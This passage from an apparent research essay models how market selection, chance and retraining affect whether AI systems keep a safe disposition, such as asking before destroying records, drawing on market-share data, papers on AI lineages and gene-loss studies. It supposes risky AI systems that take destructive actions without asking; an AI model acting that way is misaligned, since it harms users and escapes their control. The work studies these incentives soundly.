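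### From selection strength to years

If the two systems are equally useful in ordinary work, the log of the ratio of safe to risky market share rises by βs a year, where β is the switching sensitivity. For the risky system to fall from 50% of the market to 1%, that ratio has to rise from 1 to 99, which takes ln(99)/(βs) years. The last row of the table uses a β of 10 per year, so a 1% difference in value changes the ratio by about 10% a year. Even the fast case takes 48 years, about twelve times as long as ChatGPT has existed.

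Ten is also the highest possible β for users who compare only their latest results, since a user loses 0.1 years of service from a single failure. Users who pool their evidence could respond faster.

### How readily choosers switch

None of the available studies measures β directly, but it can be roughly estimated from how choosers respond to price, since a lower price makes a system more valuable to them. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of AI models. When a company hosting a model cut its price by 1%, its usage rose by about 1.1%. If a service is worth exactly its fee and choosers adjust once a year, β is about 1.1. If the service is worth twice its fee, β is about 2.2, because the same price cut is a smaller share of the value. However, the competing hosts offered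 the same open-source model, so changing hosts was probably easier than changing lineages. OpenRouter's software also made some of the choices.

*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, which would put β below 0.1. This estimate is probably too low, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which hides some of the response to price.

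A larger shift on the same marketplace suggests a higher β. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models, whose developers control all access, handled about 80% of the traffic in mid-2025, although they cost around six times as much as open ones. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US laboratories handled 23%. If the lower price of open models drove the entire change, β would be about 3. This is a rough estimate, because the two percentages cover different groups of models and open models may also have improved.

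Consumers' choices have shifted quickly too. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb of each AI assistant's share of website visits. Between October 2025 and September 2026, ChatGPT's share fell from 71.8% to 56.4%, while Google's Gemini rose from 13.6% to 25.0% and Anthropic's Claude from 2.3% to 9.6%. The natural log of the ratio of Gemini's share to ChatGPT's rose at a rate of 0.93 per year, and the equivalent for Claude rose at 1.8 per year.

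In the model, each of these rates equals β times a difference in value. If β were 2, Claude's advantage over ChatGPT would have to equal 91% of the service's yearly value, which is hard to believe. If β were 10, an advantage of 18% would be enough. But not all of the growth reflects a better service. Infobae attributes much of Gemini's growth to distribution through Google's other products, and Claude's growth accelerated after advertisements during the Super Bowl. A β of 10 is possible but probably overstates the strength of selection. If β is 2, the three times in the table become about 9, 240 and 8,400 years.

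The figures also depend on the counting method. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports an analysis that includes mobile apps, in which ChatGPT had 81.4% of visits from July to September 2026 and Claude was ahead of Gemini. Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026) reports that, in the same analysis, ChatGPT's sessions grew by 24% in a year and Claude's by 1,901%. On that measure, Claude's log ratio to ChatGPT rose by 2.8 in a year instead of 1.8.

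### Market shares that settle

In the replicator equation, a lasting difference in value keeps shifting the market until one system has nearly all of it. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), a preliminary study later replaced by the work with Demirer, found a different pattern on OpenRouter. Use of a new model jumped and then mostly settled within a few weeks, although it sometimes kept growing more slowly. We would expect this if users want different things from a model, because a small improvement would then win over only the users who were nearly undecided.

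In that case, the conversion to years is too optimistic. Suppose a difference in value shifts the log ratio only once, by ten times the difference. The risky system's share would then fall from 50% to 47.6% in the fast case, or to 49.9% in the slow case, and stay there.

Much of the rapid turnover also takes place within lineages. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while Demirer and colleagues found little effect on other companies' models. None of the ten leading models of December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. Turnover within a lineage can't remove a disposition that the new version inherits, so β for choices between lineages is lower than the speed of model replacement suggests. Companies do overtake one another, though. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace at some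 point in 2025.

Many users could switch easily if they had a reason to. In a survey by Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, 82.4% of 170 active users had used two or more assistants in the previous six months. The survey recruited mainly through online technology communities, so the general public may switch less. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that six-month retention among new users of Claude's website had risen from 25% to 45%, so more than half were still not retained. Firms spread their use less evenly. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud service used more than one model in a given month, but most of those firms gave over 90% of their usage to a single model.

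### Reactions to news

Choosers can respond within weeks to news they care about. After OpenAI made a deal with the US Defense Department in early 2026, some users joined a boycott called QuitGPT. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026) tracks the effect through the visits assistants send to other websites. Claude's share of those visits rose from 0.92% in January to a weekly peak of 3.6%, then fell to 2.66% in April, losing about a third of the gain. ABP Live's *Claude, Gemini And Grok Are Eating Into ChatGPT's Lead* (2026) cites data from the research firm Sensor Tower showing a spike in ChatGPT app uninstalls around the time of the deal.

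The security incidents of summer 2026 had no such visible effect. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, which uses American businesses' spending records, shows that the share of businesses paying OpenAI rose 1.12 percentage points in September, to 40.6%. ChatGPT's visits reached a record the same month. Businesses' total spending on AI rose another 1.65% in October, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

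The model predicts this when k is low, as it is here because the incidents mostly harmed outsiders. But the evidence is weak, because OpenAI might have grown faster without the incidents, and Anthropic, its main rival for business customers, had incidents of its own. The boycott also shows that people sometimes leave over matters that did not harm them personally, which the formula leaves out.

### When a small everyday gain is enough

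Selection against the risky disposition fails if the risky system's everyday advantage, b, is larger than s. Suppose the service saves its user an hour each working day, and answering the safe system's questions takes 36 seconds of that hour. The risky system then has an everyday advantage of 1%, slightly more than s in the fast case. It gains market share, but the ratio of risky to safe users would take about 140 years to double. In the slow case, b is 37 times s, and the safe system's share falls from half the market to 1% in about 47 years.

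The safe system could gain market share only if it delayed its user by at most 34 seconds a day in the fast case and one second a day in the slow case. These limits don't depend on β.

Price comparisons suggest that ordinary quality could easily outweigh a rare failure. Demirer and colleagues found that one more point on an index combining eight benchmarks was associated with a 3.9% higher price. If price reflects value, a safe disposition that lowered a model's score by a quarter of a point would cancel all of s in the fast case. This is a crude guide, because prices for models with the same score can differ a hundredfold, and benchmark scores may not reflect the time a user spends answering questions.

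The everyday advantage could also be negative. A system that asks before destroying records may prevent small mistakes every week, which would give users a reason to choose it even if they have never heard of the rare failure.

### When chance dominates

The threshold for genetic drift was one divided by the effective population size. For AI systems, the closest counterpart to population size is the number of independent lineages. The number of users or running copies matters less, because all copies in a lineage share the same dispositions and are kept or discarded together.

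The counterpart of the selection coefficient is the proportional change in the ratio of market shares per generation, which equals β times s times generation length. If new versions appear every six months and β is 10, the coefficient is 0.048 in the fast case and 0.0014 in the slow case. Selection therefore needs more than about 21 independent lineages in the fast case and about 730 in the slow case. For the everyday failure, the coefficient is 1.25, so chance hardly matters.

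The market has far fewer than 730 lineages and may have fewer than 21. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) used a pool of 67 models on sale in June 2026, which belonged to 21 families. Demirer and colleagues counted 85 model creators on OpenRouter by December 2025, but only ten made closed models. Open-source developers often start from each other's models or train a small model to imitate a larger one, so models from some of the other 75 creators may share the same dispositions.

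Unequal market shares reduce the effective number further. In programming, health, marketing and many other uses, the study found usage about as concentrated as if two or three equally large firms shared it. With three equal lineages, s would have to exceed 0.067 to outweigh chance, seven times its value in the fast case. Among buyers, Ramp found that 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, so a few purchasing decisions can move much of the market for reasons unrelated to a rare failure.

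The drift rule comes from the random sampling of genes between generations, and AI companies don't gain customers through such sampling. We can instead compare selection with the size of unrelated changes in market share. The log of the ratio of Gemini's market share to ChatGPT's rose by nearly 1 in a year. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* reports that Claude's share of traffic went from 2.2% to 6.02% in one month, an increase of about 1 in its log.

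Suppose that unrelated events move the log ratio of safe to risky market share up or down by about 1 in a typical year. Over t years, selection moves it by βst, while the random changes partly cancel and move it by about the square root of t. The two effects are equal after 1/(βs)² years. With β at 10, this takes two months for the everyday failure, 110 years in the fast case and 130,000 years in the slow case.

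More lineages would shorten the wait because their unrelated gains and losses average out. With four equally large, independent lineages per disposition instead of one, the typical random change would be half as large and the wait in the fast case would fall to 28 years. Diversity therefore helps only if several lineages have the safe disposition. If only one does, a bad year for the company that makes it can remove the disposition from the market.

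### When retraining removes the disposition

A safe disposition can also disappear because a new version fails to inherit it. Let x be the share of systems with the safe disposition, and u the chance that a system loses it in one generation. With a generation of half a year, selection raises x by βs/2 × x(1 − x) per generation, while retraining lowers it by ux. The two balance when

1 − x = u / (βs/2).

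Geneticists use the same reasoning to calculate how common a harmful mutation remains when selection removes it and new mutations produce it. If 1% of systems lose the disposition in each generation and β is 10, at balance 21% of systems lack it in the fast case and under 1% lack it for the everyday failure. In the slow case, the right-hand side is about 7. Since no share can exceed 1, there is no balance and the safe disposition eventually disappears, though half of the systems would take about 36 years to lose it.

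Selection can maintain the disposition only if the chance of losing it is below 4.8% per generation in the fast case and 0.14% in the slow case. The true chance is unknown. The changes that Williams and colleagues measured between versions of GPT-5 don't show how often a safe disposition disappears, and developers may not test for a disposition that matters once in ten years.

Retraining can restore a disposition as well as remove it. If each happens 1% of the time per generation, about 52% of systems would have the safe disposition in the slow case, compared with 50% without selection. Its survival would then depend almost entirely on what developers do in training.

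All these results for chance and retraining become worse if choosers respond less readily.

| | β = 10 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent lineages needed, fast case | 21 | 105 |
| Independent lineages needed, slow case | 730 | 3,700 |
| Systems lacking the safe disposition, fast case | 21% | all, eventually |
| Systems lacking the safe disposition, slow case | all, eventually | all, eventually |

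They also get worse if the risky system has an everyday advantage, because selection then favours the safe system only by the difference s − b. With β at 10 and an everyday advantage of 0.5%, the fast case requires 44 lineages, and 44% of systems lack the safe disposition.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the fast or slow case. It gives the ratio of the highest s to the lowest.

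| Input | Range | Effect on s, fast case | Effect on s, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss L | 0.05 to 50 years of service | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Revelation delay T | 10 days to 4.2 years | 2.3-fold | 150-fold |
| Failure probability q | 0.01 to 1 | 100-fold | 100-fold |
| Chooser's share k | 0.02 to 0.9 | 45-fold | 45-fold |
| Replacement rate h | 0 to 1 per year | 1.3-fold | 20-fold |
| Trigger frequency f | 0.02 to 0.29 per year | 14-fold | 14-fold |
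| Discount rate ρ | 0.14 to 0.44 per year | 1.1-fold | 2.5-fold |

Most of the ranges come from earlier examples. The delays range from that of the Hugging Face intrusion to the median delay for safety problems in approved drugs, and k ranges from the employee's share to the share of an accounting firm liable for its clients' losses. The range for f reflects the uncertainty in estimating it from three crises in 30 years. The range for q and the lower limit for L are assumptions, and making either range wider or narrower would change where that variable ranks.

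The loss L comes first in both cases because failures can range from a spoiled afternoon to the ruin of a firm. As explained earlier, increases in L matter only up to the most the chooser can lose. Since k and L must refer to the same chooser, multiplying their ranges would exaggerate the uncertainty. The calculation sets q to its maximum of 1, so a more realistic value can only lower s. If the risky system fails in one case out of five, s is 0.0019 in the fast case.

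The discount rate usually matters little. The 24% growth in ChatGPT's sessions corresponds to a ρ of 0.22, close to the value used here, and the 37% growth that Search Engine Journal reports for six assistants together corresponds to 0.31. The rate matters more for a system that grows as fast as Claude, whose sessions multiplied twentyfold in a year, giving a ρ of 3. If choosers count known incidents without allowing for this growth, a failure from three months ago keeps only 47% of its weight, and s in the fast case is halved.

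For changes as small as a factor of two, which one raises s most depends on how long the delay already is. Doubling k doubles s in both cases. Halving the delay raises s by only 2.5% in the fast case, but multiplies it by six in the slow case, where the delay falls from three years to 18 months. Halving the replacement rate in the slow case multiplies s by 4.5, and halving the discount rate multiplies it by 1.35. In general, halving the delay raises s more than doubling k does if (ρ + h)T is greater than about 1.4. With ρ at 0.2, that means a delay of more than 14 months if h is 1, or more than seven years if h is 0.

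The slow case is probably too pessimistic for well-known companies, because blame for one version seems to carry over to the next through the company's name. If h is 0 and failures still take three years to surface, s is 0.0055, twenty times its value in the slow case. With β at 10, selection then needs 36 independent lineages, and 36% of systems lack the safe disposition if retraining removes it at 1% per generation. An everyday advantage of 1% would still outweigh s, unless the chooser lost more than about nine and a half weeks of the service's value in a failure. With h at 1, the loss would have to exceed 3.7 years' worth.

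## Correcting for events that hit every copy at once

In the once-a-decade calculation, users' failures were independent, so they counted against the risky system a little every year. But all copies of an AI system run on the same learned parameters, so a single event can make them fail together. A regulator or the developer may then withdraw most of them at once.

Suppose such an event happens once every ten years on average and destroys 99% of the risky lineage. The lineage's simple average loss is 0.1 × 0.99, or 0.099, a year. But losses multiply over time, since two events leave 1% of 1%, so we add them up using the logarithm of the lineage's size. Each event lowers that logarithm by ln(100), or 4.6, so expected log growth falls by 0.1 × ln(100), or 0.46, a year.

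Over a century, the simple average shrinks the lineage to about 1/20,000 of the size it would otherwise have had. That is the correct mean over all possible histories, but about 90% of it comes from the one history in 22,000 with no events. A typical century has ten events, which together reduce the lineage to 10^-20 of the size it would otherwise have had. If copies failed independently, a lineage of millions would lose close to 9.9% every year, and the simple average would describe it well.

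| Share of the lineage that one event destroys | Simple average, per year | Fall in log growth, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.069 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.099 | 0.46 |
| 99.9% | 0.100 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.100 | unlimited |

The choice of measure can reverse the prediction. If the risky system's everyday advantage, b, is 0.02 and the switching sensitivity, β, is 10, the log ratio of risky to safe users rises by 0.2 a year between events. This is more than 0.099, so the risky lineage wins on the simple average, but the safe lineage wins in the long run because 0.2 is less than 0.46.

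This long-run result can take decades to appear, however. The chance of no event in ten years is 37%, and until one comes the risky lineage keeps its everyday advantage. Starting from half the market, it would hold 88% after ten years without an event. An event then would cut its share to 7%, and it would need another 23 years without an event to return to 88%, which has a 10% chance. The risky lineage still has a 12% chance of being ahead after 50 years and a 3% chance after 100.

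### When no safe lineage is left

The comparison of log growth assumes that both lineages are still on sale when the event comes. With b at 0.04, the log ratio moves towards the risky lineage by 0.4 a year between events. That is still less than 0.46, so the safe lineage should win eventually. But there is a 32% chance of going 11.5 years without an event, and in that time the safe lineage's share would fall from half the market to 1%.

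If the developer of the last safe system stops selling it before the event, every lineage on the market has the risky disposition when the event arrives. Even if the event destroys 99% of each lineage, their relative sizes stay the same, so it doesn't select for anything. A safe system can then return only if someone builds a new one or puts an old version back on sale.

If the safe lineage still had even 1% of the market, the same event would raise its share to about half by shrinking the risky lineage to a hundredth of its size. A few buyers who keep using the safe system through years without such an event therefore preserve the variation that selection can act on.

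### Spreading copies across two actions

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) analyse which lineages grow fastest when all their copies share a risk. In each generation of their model, every copy meets the same situation and either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct. The environment then rewards one of these actions, the same one for every copy. Only the copies that chose it reproduce.

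Suppose the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. A copy that always completes the task succeeds 80% of the time, which is the best any single copy can do. But if all copies behave this way, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. The lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

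Let w be the probability that the environment rewards the task in some situation, and a the share of copies that complete it. (The paper writes f for this share and s for the situation, but both letters already have other meanings here.) Compared with the best division of its copies, the lineage forgoes log growth of

D = w ln(w/a) + (1 − w) ln((1 − w)/(1 − a))

each time the situation arises. D is zero when a equals w. Over all situations, the growth forgone per generation is

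Σ f_i D_i,

where f_i is the probability that situation i arises in a given generation. Rarity therefore dilutes selection just as the trigger frequency f does in the market model. If w is 0.8 and a is 0.95, D is 0.14, but a situation that arises in one generation out of a hundred contributes only 0.0014. One difference is that f_i counts occasions on which the whole lineage meets the situation, so it corresponds to events that are rare worldwide, not to events that are rare for each user.

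The dilution fails when D is infinite, which happens if every copy takes an action that the environment sometimes punishes with elimination. Brennan and colleagues show that such a lineage dies out after 1/(punishment probability) generations on average. If new versions appear every six months and the punishing event comes once a decade, the probability is about 0.05 per generation, and the lineage lasts about 20 generations, or ten years, because even an infinite penalty has no effect until the event occurs.

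The number of events also limits how much selection can achieve. Suppose a population contains many lineages, spread evenly over all values of a, and none of them learns. Brennan and colleagues show that selection then changes the average a in the same way as a simple rule for learning from counts. If the environment always punishes the task action in a certain situation, the average a falls from one half to one third after the first occurrence and to one twelfth after ten, which takes about a century for a once-a-decade event.

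### Selection can favour a mixture

In reality, copies that take the wrong action may keep some of their successors, and caution may slow growth only slightly. Brennan and colleagues give a formula for this case, which we can apply to the risky and safe file managers. Suppose each six-month generation has a 5% chance of an event that destroys 99% of the copies willing to go ahead without asking. In a generation without an event, cautious copies grow 10% less than the others, which roughly corresponds to an everyday advantage of 0.02 with β at 10.

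| Copies that go ahead without asking | Expected log growth per generation, relative to a risky lineage in quiet times |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| None | −0.10 |
| 51% | −0.083 |

The cautious lineage outgrows the risky one, but a lineage in which about half the copies are risky outgrows both, because its cautious copies limit its losses in the event and its risky copies have the advantage the rest of the time. The lineage with the fastest long-run growth can therefore still do a great deal of harm when the event happens.

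A lineage can spread its risk in this way only if its copies behave differently, and shared parameters may make them all act alike. Training may also fail to produce the mixture of behaviors. In experiments with small neural networks, Brennan and colleagues found that networks trained to repeat their own rewarded actions moved towards always taking the action that earned rewards more often. Networks that learned to predict which action would earn the reward, and kept training on their whole history, came close to the best mixture.

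The benefit of a mixture also depends on how much of the risk is shared. In the example where the task is rewarded 80% of the time, the best share of copies completing it is 80% if all copies always face the same outcome. That share rises to 88% if they all face the same outcome in half of all generations, and to 97% if this happens in a tenth of them. With no shared risk, all copies should complete the task, and maximizing the simple average gives the right answer.

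The model leaves out some choices that matter in practice. For example, its copies can't ask for clarification, as the safe file manager does. Brennan and colleagues also caution that nobody has yet shown that real language models behave as the model predicts.

### When one failure ends the whole deployment

Even when copies fail independently, one failure can affect them all, as when a regulator withdraws a model after one copy causes a disaster. The risk to the lineage then grows with the number of users. Suppose ten million people use the risky system, each encounters the triggering situation once a decade, and the failure probability q is one in a million. Each user then has one failure every ten million years on average, so even a loss worth 1,000 years of service gives a selection strength, s, of only 0.0001. But the ten million users together have about one failure a year, so the lineage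 would last about a year on average.

Brennan and colleagues calculate how likely learning systems are to survive this kind of punishment. One system starts out as cautious as if it had already seen the environment punish the forbidden action 10,000 times. A single copy has a 98.6% chance of getting through 139 encounters without a violation, but the chance that all 100 copies in a deployment do so is only 25%.

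Ruling the action out completely would prevent every violation, but the rule may be wrong. If humans actually reward the forbidden action in 5% of encounters, a lineage that never takes it dies out after 20 encounters on average, assuming that copies which miss a reward leave no successors. In most markets an overcautious system would lose only some of its customers, so the model probably overstates the harm of a mistaken prohibition.

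### Restoring helpful copies after a failure

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a different rare event, in which the AI lineage itself fails, for example because of a fault in its shared parameters or a shortage of energy. Humans then restore some of the copies, preferring those that have helped them. The event strikes helpful and unhelpful copies alike and does not consist of a bad disposition being triggered, so the results can't be used to estimate s for a once-a-decade failure, although the mathematics is closely related.

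Let p be the probability of such a failure, or shock, in one generation. Let c be the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping, and y the share of copies that help. If humans restore only the helpful copies and nobody else can restore any, the lineage's size after a shock is proportional to y. In a normal generation it is proportional to 1 − cy. Apart from a constant, expected log growth is therefore

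p ln y + (1 − p) ln(1 − cy),

which is highest when y equals p/c, or when every copy helps if p exceeds c. At p = 0.05 and c = 0.10, half the copies help. At p = 0.02, only a fifth do.

This is the most that restoration alone can achieve, because humans may restore the wrong copies. Let v be their targeting accuracy, so that a helpful copy is restored with probability v and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − v. (Lo and Zhao call this accuracy s.) The share of helpful copies that selection favours is then

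y = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − v)/(2v − 1),

or zero if this is negative.

| Targeting accuracy v | Helpful share, p = 0.05 and c = 0.10 | Helpful share, p = 0.02 and c = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 95% | 45% | 15% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

Poor targeting matters because it gives unhelpful copies some protection without their helping. Helpful behaviour disappears when accuracy falls to about 74% in the first case and 86% in the second. The ability to recover without humans has a similar effect. At p = 0.02, no helpful behaviour survives once copies can restore themselves about a fifth as well as humans can, however accurate the targeting is.

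If all copies in a lineage act alike, the outcome is all or nothing. Mixing helping with not helping then gives no protection, and selection favours either always helping or never helping. With p at 0.05, c at 0.10 and no ability to recover without humans, selection favours always helping if targeting is at least 88% accurate.

Rewards in normal times are more effective. If the extra reward for helpful copies makes up for what they lose by helping, selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps, even if shocks are extremely rare.

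Lo and Zhao warn that the bound p/c depends on the length of a generation, because p and c are both measured per generation. If generations become half as long, p falls from 0.05 to about 0.025. If helping still reduces what a copy earns in a generation by 10%, the bound falls from one half to one quarter. The bound of one half therefore means little unless we know how long a generation is. The market model avoids this problem in s because its frequencies and discounts are per year.

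The value of p is also uncertain. Lo and Zhao know of no record of past events from which to estimate it, and they assume a range from 0.001 to 0.05 for a sensitivity test. The example with half the copies helping uses p = 0.05. With p = 0.001 and c still at 0.10, the bound is 1%.

### How long adjustment takes

A population may take a very long time to reach the share that selection favours. Lo and Zhao simulated 101 types of AI lineage whose helpful share ranged from zero to one. For 40 generations, humans penalized unhelpful copies and rewarded helpful ones. When this control ended, the average helpful share was far above the long-run level that selection would support, which was 0.48, 0.20 or 0.38 in the three cases examined. It still averaged at least 0.87 over the next 50 generations.

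The median time to come within 0.05 of the long-run share ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. Lo and Zhao treat a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year, so 600 generations would take at least 150 years and 2,200 could take up to 2,200 years. These times depend on the simulation's settings and are not forecasts, but they show that we may learn little about what incentives favour from the behaviour we observe after they change.

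Adjustment is slow mainly because lineages close to the best mixture grow at almost the same rate. With p at 0.05, c at 0.10 and perfect targeting, a lineage with 50% helpful copies grows only about 0.03% faster per generation than one with 45%, so it would take about 2,500 generations to double in size relative to the other. Rare lineages also need time to catch up. One that starts at 1% of a rival's size, with log growth higher by 0.01 per generation, takes at least 460 generations on average to overtake it.

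Behaviour can also change through learning. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion paper, compares selection among fixed types with lineages that pass on what they have learned and with lineages that also search for better behaviour. If learning is fast enough, lineages that learn adapt faster than selection alone allows, and those that also search adapt faster still. The simulated times therefore apply only where neither the systems nor their developers respond to experience. Faster adaptation helps only if it moves behaviour towards the safe disposition, and in the quiet years between rare events it may well move behaviour away from it.

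### When to replace the simple formula

Shared failures alone do not make the formula for s wrong. In the replicator equation, each loss shifts the log ratio of market shares, and the shifts add up the same way whether they come gradually or all at once. Suppose an event every ten years makes every user of the risky system lose 0.1 years of service. With β at 10, the log ratio shifts by 1 at each event, or by 0.1 a year on average. Independent failures with the same average loss would also shift it by 0.1 a year.

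The error comes from treating the destruction of 99% of a lineage as a loss of 0.99. Destroying that many copies shifts the log ratio by 4.6, which with β at 10 has the same effect as each chooser losing 0.46 years of service. If users leave because of their own losses and a regulator also shuts down copies, the two shifts add. A chooser's loss has a ceiling, but the shift from the shutdown keeps growing as the fraction of surviving copies approaches zero.

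In the table below, d is the share of the lineage that an event removes, and N is the number of users.

| Case | What to calculate |
|---|---|
| Choosers respond gradually and in proportion to their losses | s, compared with b |
| An event removes a large share of the copies directly | fq × ln(1/(1 − d)), compared with βb |
| One failure anywhere ends the lineage | Average survival time of 1/(Nfq) years |
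| The period of interest, t years, is short compared with the time between worldwide events | Chance of no event, exp(−ft), and the market shares reached by then |
| No safe lineage is on sale when the event comes | No selection from the event between safe and risky systems |

When the event removes copies directly, market shares change even if choosers haven't traced the failure, so the formula for log growth needs no discount for the revelation delay. The delay still matters if the regulator acts only after a long investigation, because the risky lineage keeps gaining users in the meantime.

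If an event removes half the lineage, log growth falls by only about 40% more than the simple average. If it removes 99%, the fall is 4.7 times the simple average. Even that difference is smaller than the fourteenfold uncertainty in the earlier estimate of the trigger frequency, and the value of d is itself a guess. The correction therefore matters most when an event could eliminate almost all of a lineage, or when the everyday advantage is large enough to remove the safe alternative first.

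## Checking the model against rarely used genes and rare losses

The results so far are calculations, but researchers outside AI have tested two of the ideas behind them. The first is that rarity weakens selection. If it does, organisms should gradually lose traits they seldom use. The second is that people give rare losses too little weight. If they do, the true selection strength, s, is lower than the formula gives, because the formula counts each loss at its full average size.

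### Genes that an amoeba uses only when it starves

The amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as single cells. When food runs out, the cells gather into a slug, which turns into a stalk with spores on top. The stalk cells die. Many generations pass between these social stages, so selection can only rarely act on a gene that works only in the social stage.

*Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* analyzes DNA from 67 wild strains. It compares 1,650 social genes, which have more than 90% of their activity in the social stage, with random sets of active genes. The social genes varied more between strains, both in changes that alter a protein and in synonymous changes, which alter the DNA but not the protein.

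Conflict could also cause high variation. When two strains share a slug, each does better if the other supplies the stalk, which could drive rapid evolution or maintain several strategies. The explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Variation between strains | Frequency of the variants |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race in which each winning variant replaces the last | Low | Mostly rare |
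| Lasting mixture of rival strategies | High, mainly in changes that alter proteins | Many are common |
| Diluted selection | High in both kinds of change | Mostly rare |
| Found in the social genes | High in both kinds of change | Mostly rare |

The social genes were also damaged more often. In 79 of them, at least one strain had a mutation that cuts the protein short, while random sets of the same size usually had between 46 and 72 such genes. Twelve were partly or completely missing in some strains, compared with two to ten in the random sets.

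The researchers then looked at the genes where conflict should matter most. They found no unusual variation in 190 genes that are more active when strains mix, or in 99 genes that, when mutated, let a strain take more than its share of the spores. A third set of 1,901 genes, which differ in activity between future stalk cells and future spore cells, did vary more, but the excess disappeared when the researchers removed the genes used only in the social stage. Genes that were silent at every stage measured, and presumably work in other circumstances, showed the same high variation as the social genes, although they have no known part in social life.

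The difference remained among social genes that related species also use during development, and among the most active ones. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that social genes vary more because the amoeba can do without them. On average, changes that alter proteins also built up more slowly in the social genes than synonymous changes did, as we would expect if selection were still removing some of the harmful ones.

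The argument assumes that selection also acts on synonymous changes, since otherwise weaker selection would not make them more common. *Inferring Adaptive Codon Preference to Understand Sources of Selection* (de Oliveira, Morales and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up on the same amoeba, found that mutation alone explained 83% of the variation in how often it uses each of the codons that encode the same amino acid. The paper attributed the rest to selection, so the assumption looks reasonable.

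The evidence against conflict is strong because several independent tests agree. However, the study compares two groups of genes without measuring how many generations pass between social stages. It therefore supports the claim that selection weakens with disuse, but cannot show that selection falls in proportion to the trigger frequency, f, as the market formula assumes.

### Plant genes that respond to few conditions

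*Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression* (Roberts and Josephs, 2023) comes closer to testing a graded relationship. It uses 24,101 measurements, from 306 published studies, of gene activity in *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that is the standard laboratory plant. The plants had grown under more than 200 conditions, including cold, short days and fungal infection.

Roberts and Josephs scored each gene from 0, for equal activity under all conditions, to 1, for activity under only one. They divided the gene's activity under each condition by its highest activity, subtracted each result from 1, added up the differences and divided the total by one less than the number of conditions. A gene that is fully active under one of five conditions and half as active under the other four scores 0.5.

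The researchers compared these scores with genetic differences among 1,135 wild lines of the plant and between the plant and a related species. In leaves, the most specialized quarter of genes had 0.061 protein-altering differences from the related species per possible site, compared with 0.025 in the least specialized quarter. Measures of selection for new variants differed much less, which suggests that selection against harmful changes was weaker in the specialized genes.

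This contrast makes specialization look more important than it probably is. Specialized genes also differ from others in length, average activity and the number of tissues that use them. After adjusting for these and for differences between laboratories, the specialization score had correlations of 0.13 and 0.16 with the two measures of genetic difference. Squared, these correlations correspond to about 2% of the variation in gene rankings. When Roberts and Josephs restricted the data to five conditions under which every tissue had been measured, the relationship held in flowers and fruit but generally not in other tissues.

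Cause and effect may also be reversed, with selection on a gene weakening before the gene became specialized. And the number of laboratory treatments that activate a gene is a poor measure of how often a wild plant meets those conditions. A gene that responds only to cold, for example, might be in use every winter. The plant data therefore show that seldom-used genes tend to be less protected across a whole genome, but we can't estimate from them how much protection a given value of f removes.

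### Bacteria that stopped making spores

Experiments can avoid the problem of cause and effect because the researchers decide when a trait is needed. The bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* makes hardy spores when it starves. Maughan, Masel and colleagues (2007) analysed five populations grown for 6,000 generations in a sugary liquid that suppresses spore formation (*The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation*).

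Bacteria could lose the ability to make spores in two ways. Random mutations could break the process while it goes unused, which corresponds to retraining that happens to remove a safe disposition from an AI system. Or bacteria that cannot make spores could grow faster than those that can, which corresponds to the everyday advantage, b, of the risky system.

The two produce different patterns over time. Suppose that one cell in 10,000 loses the ability in each generation. The table shows what happens if the loss doesn't affect growth and if it speeds up growth by 0.1% per generation.

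| Share of cells that have lost the ability | No effect on growth | Growth faster by 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| After 2,000 generations | 18% | 42% |
| After 6,000 generations | 45% | 98.5% |

Using simulations and regression, Maughan and colleagues found that mutation alone could explain the loss in four of the five populations, and found evidence that selection had helped in only one. This supports decay through disuse, but selection may also have contributed in the other four, since a small growth advantage would be hard to detect in five populations.

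Later work on one of the evolved strains fits this account. Maughan, Birky and Nicholson (2008), in *Transcriptome Divergence and the Loss of Plasticity in Bacillus subtilis*, found that the strain no longer started making spores but had lost no large stretches of DNA, so small mutations must have caused the loss of spore-making.

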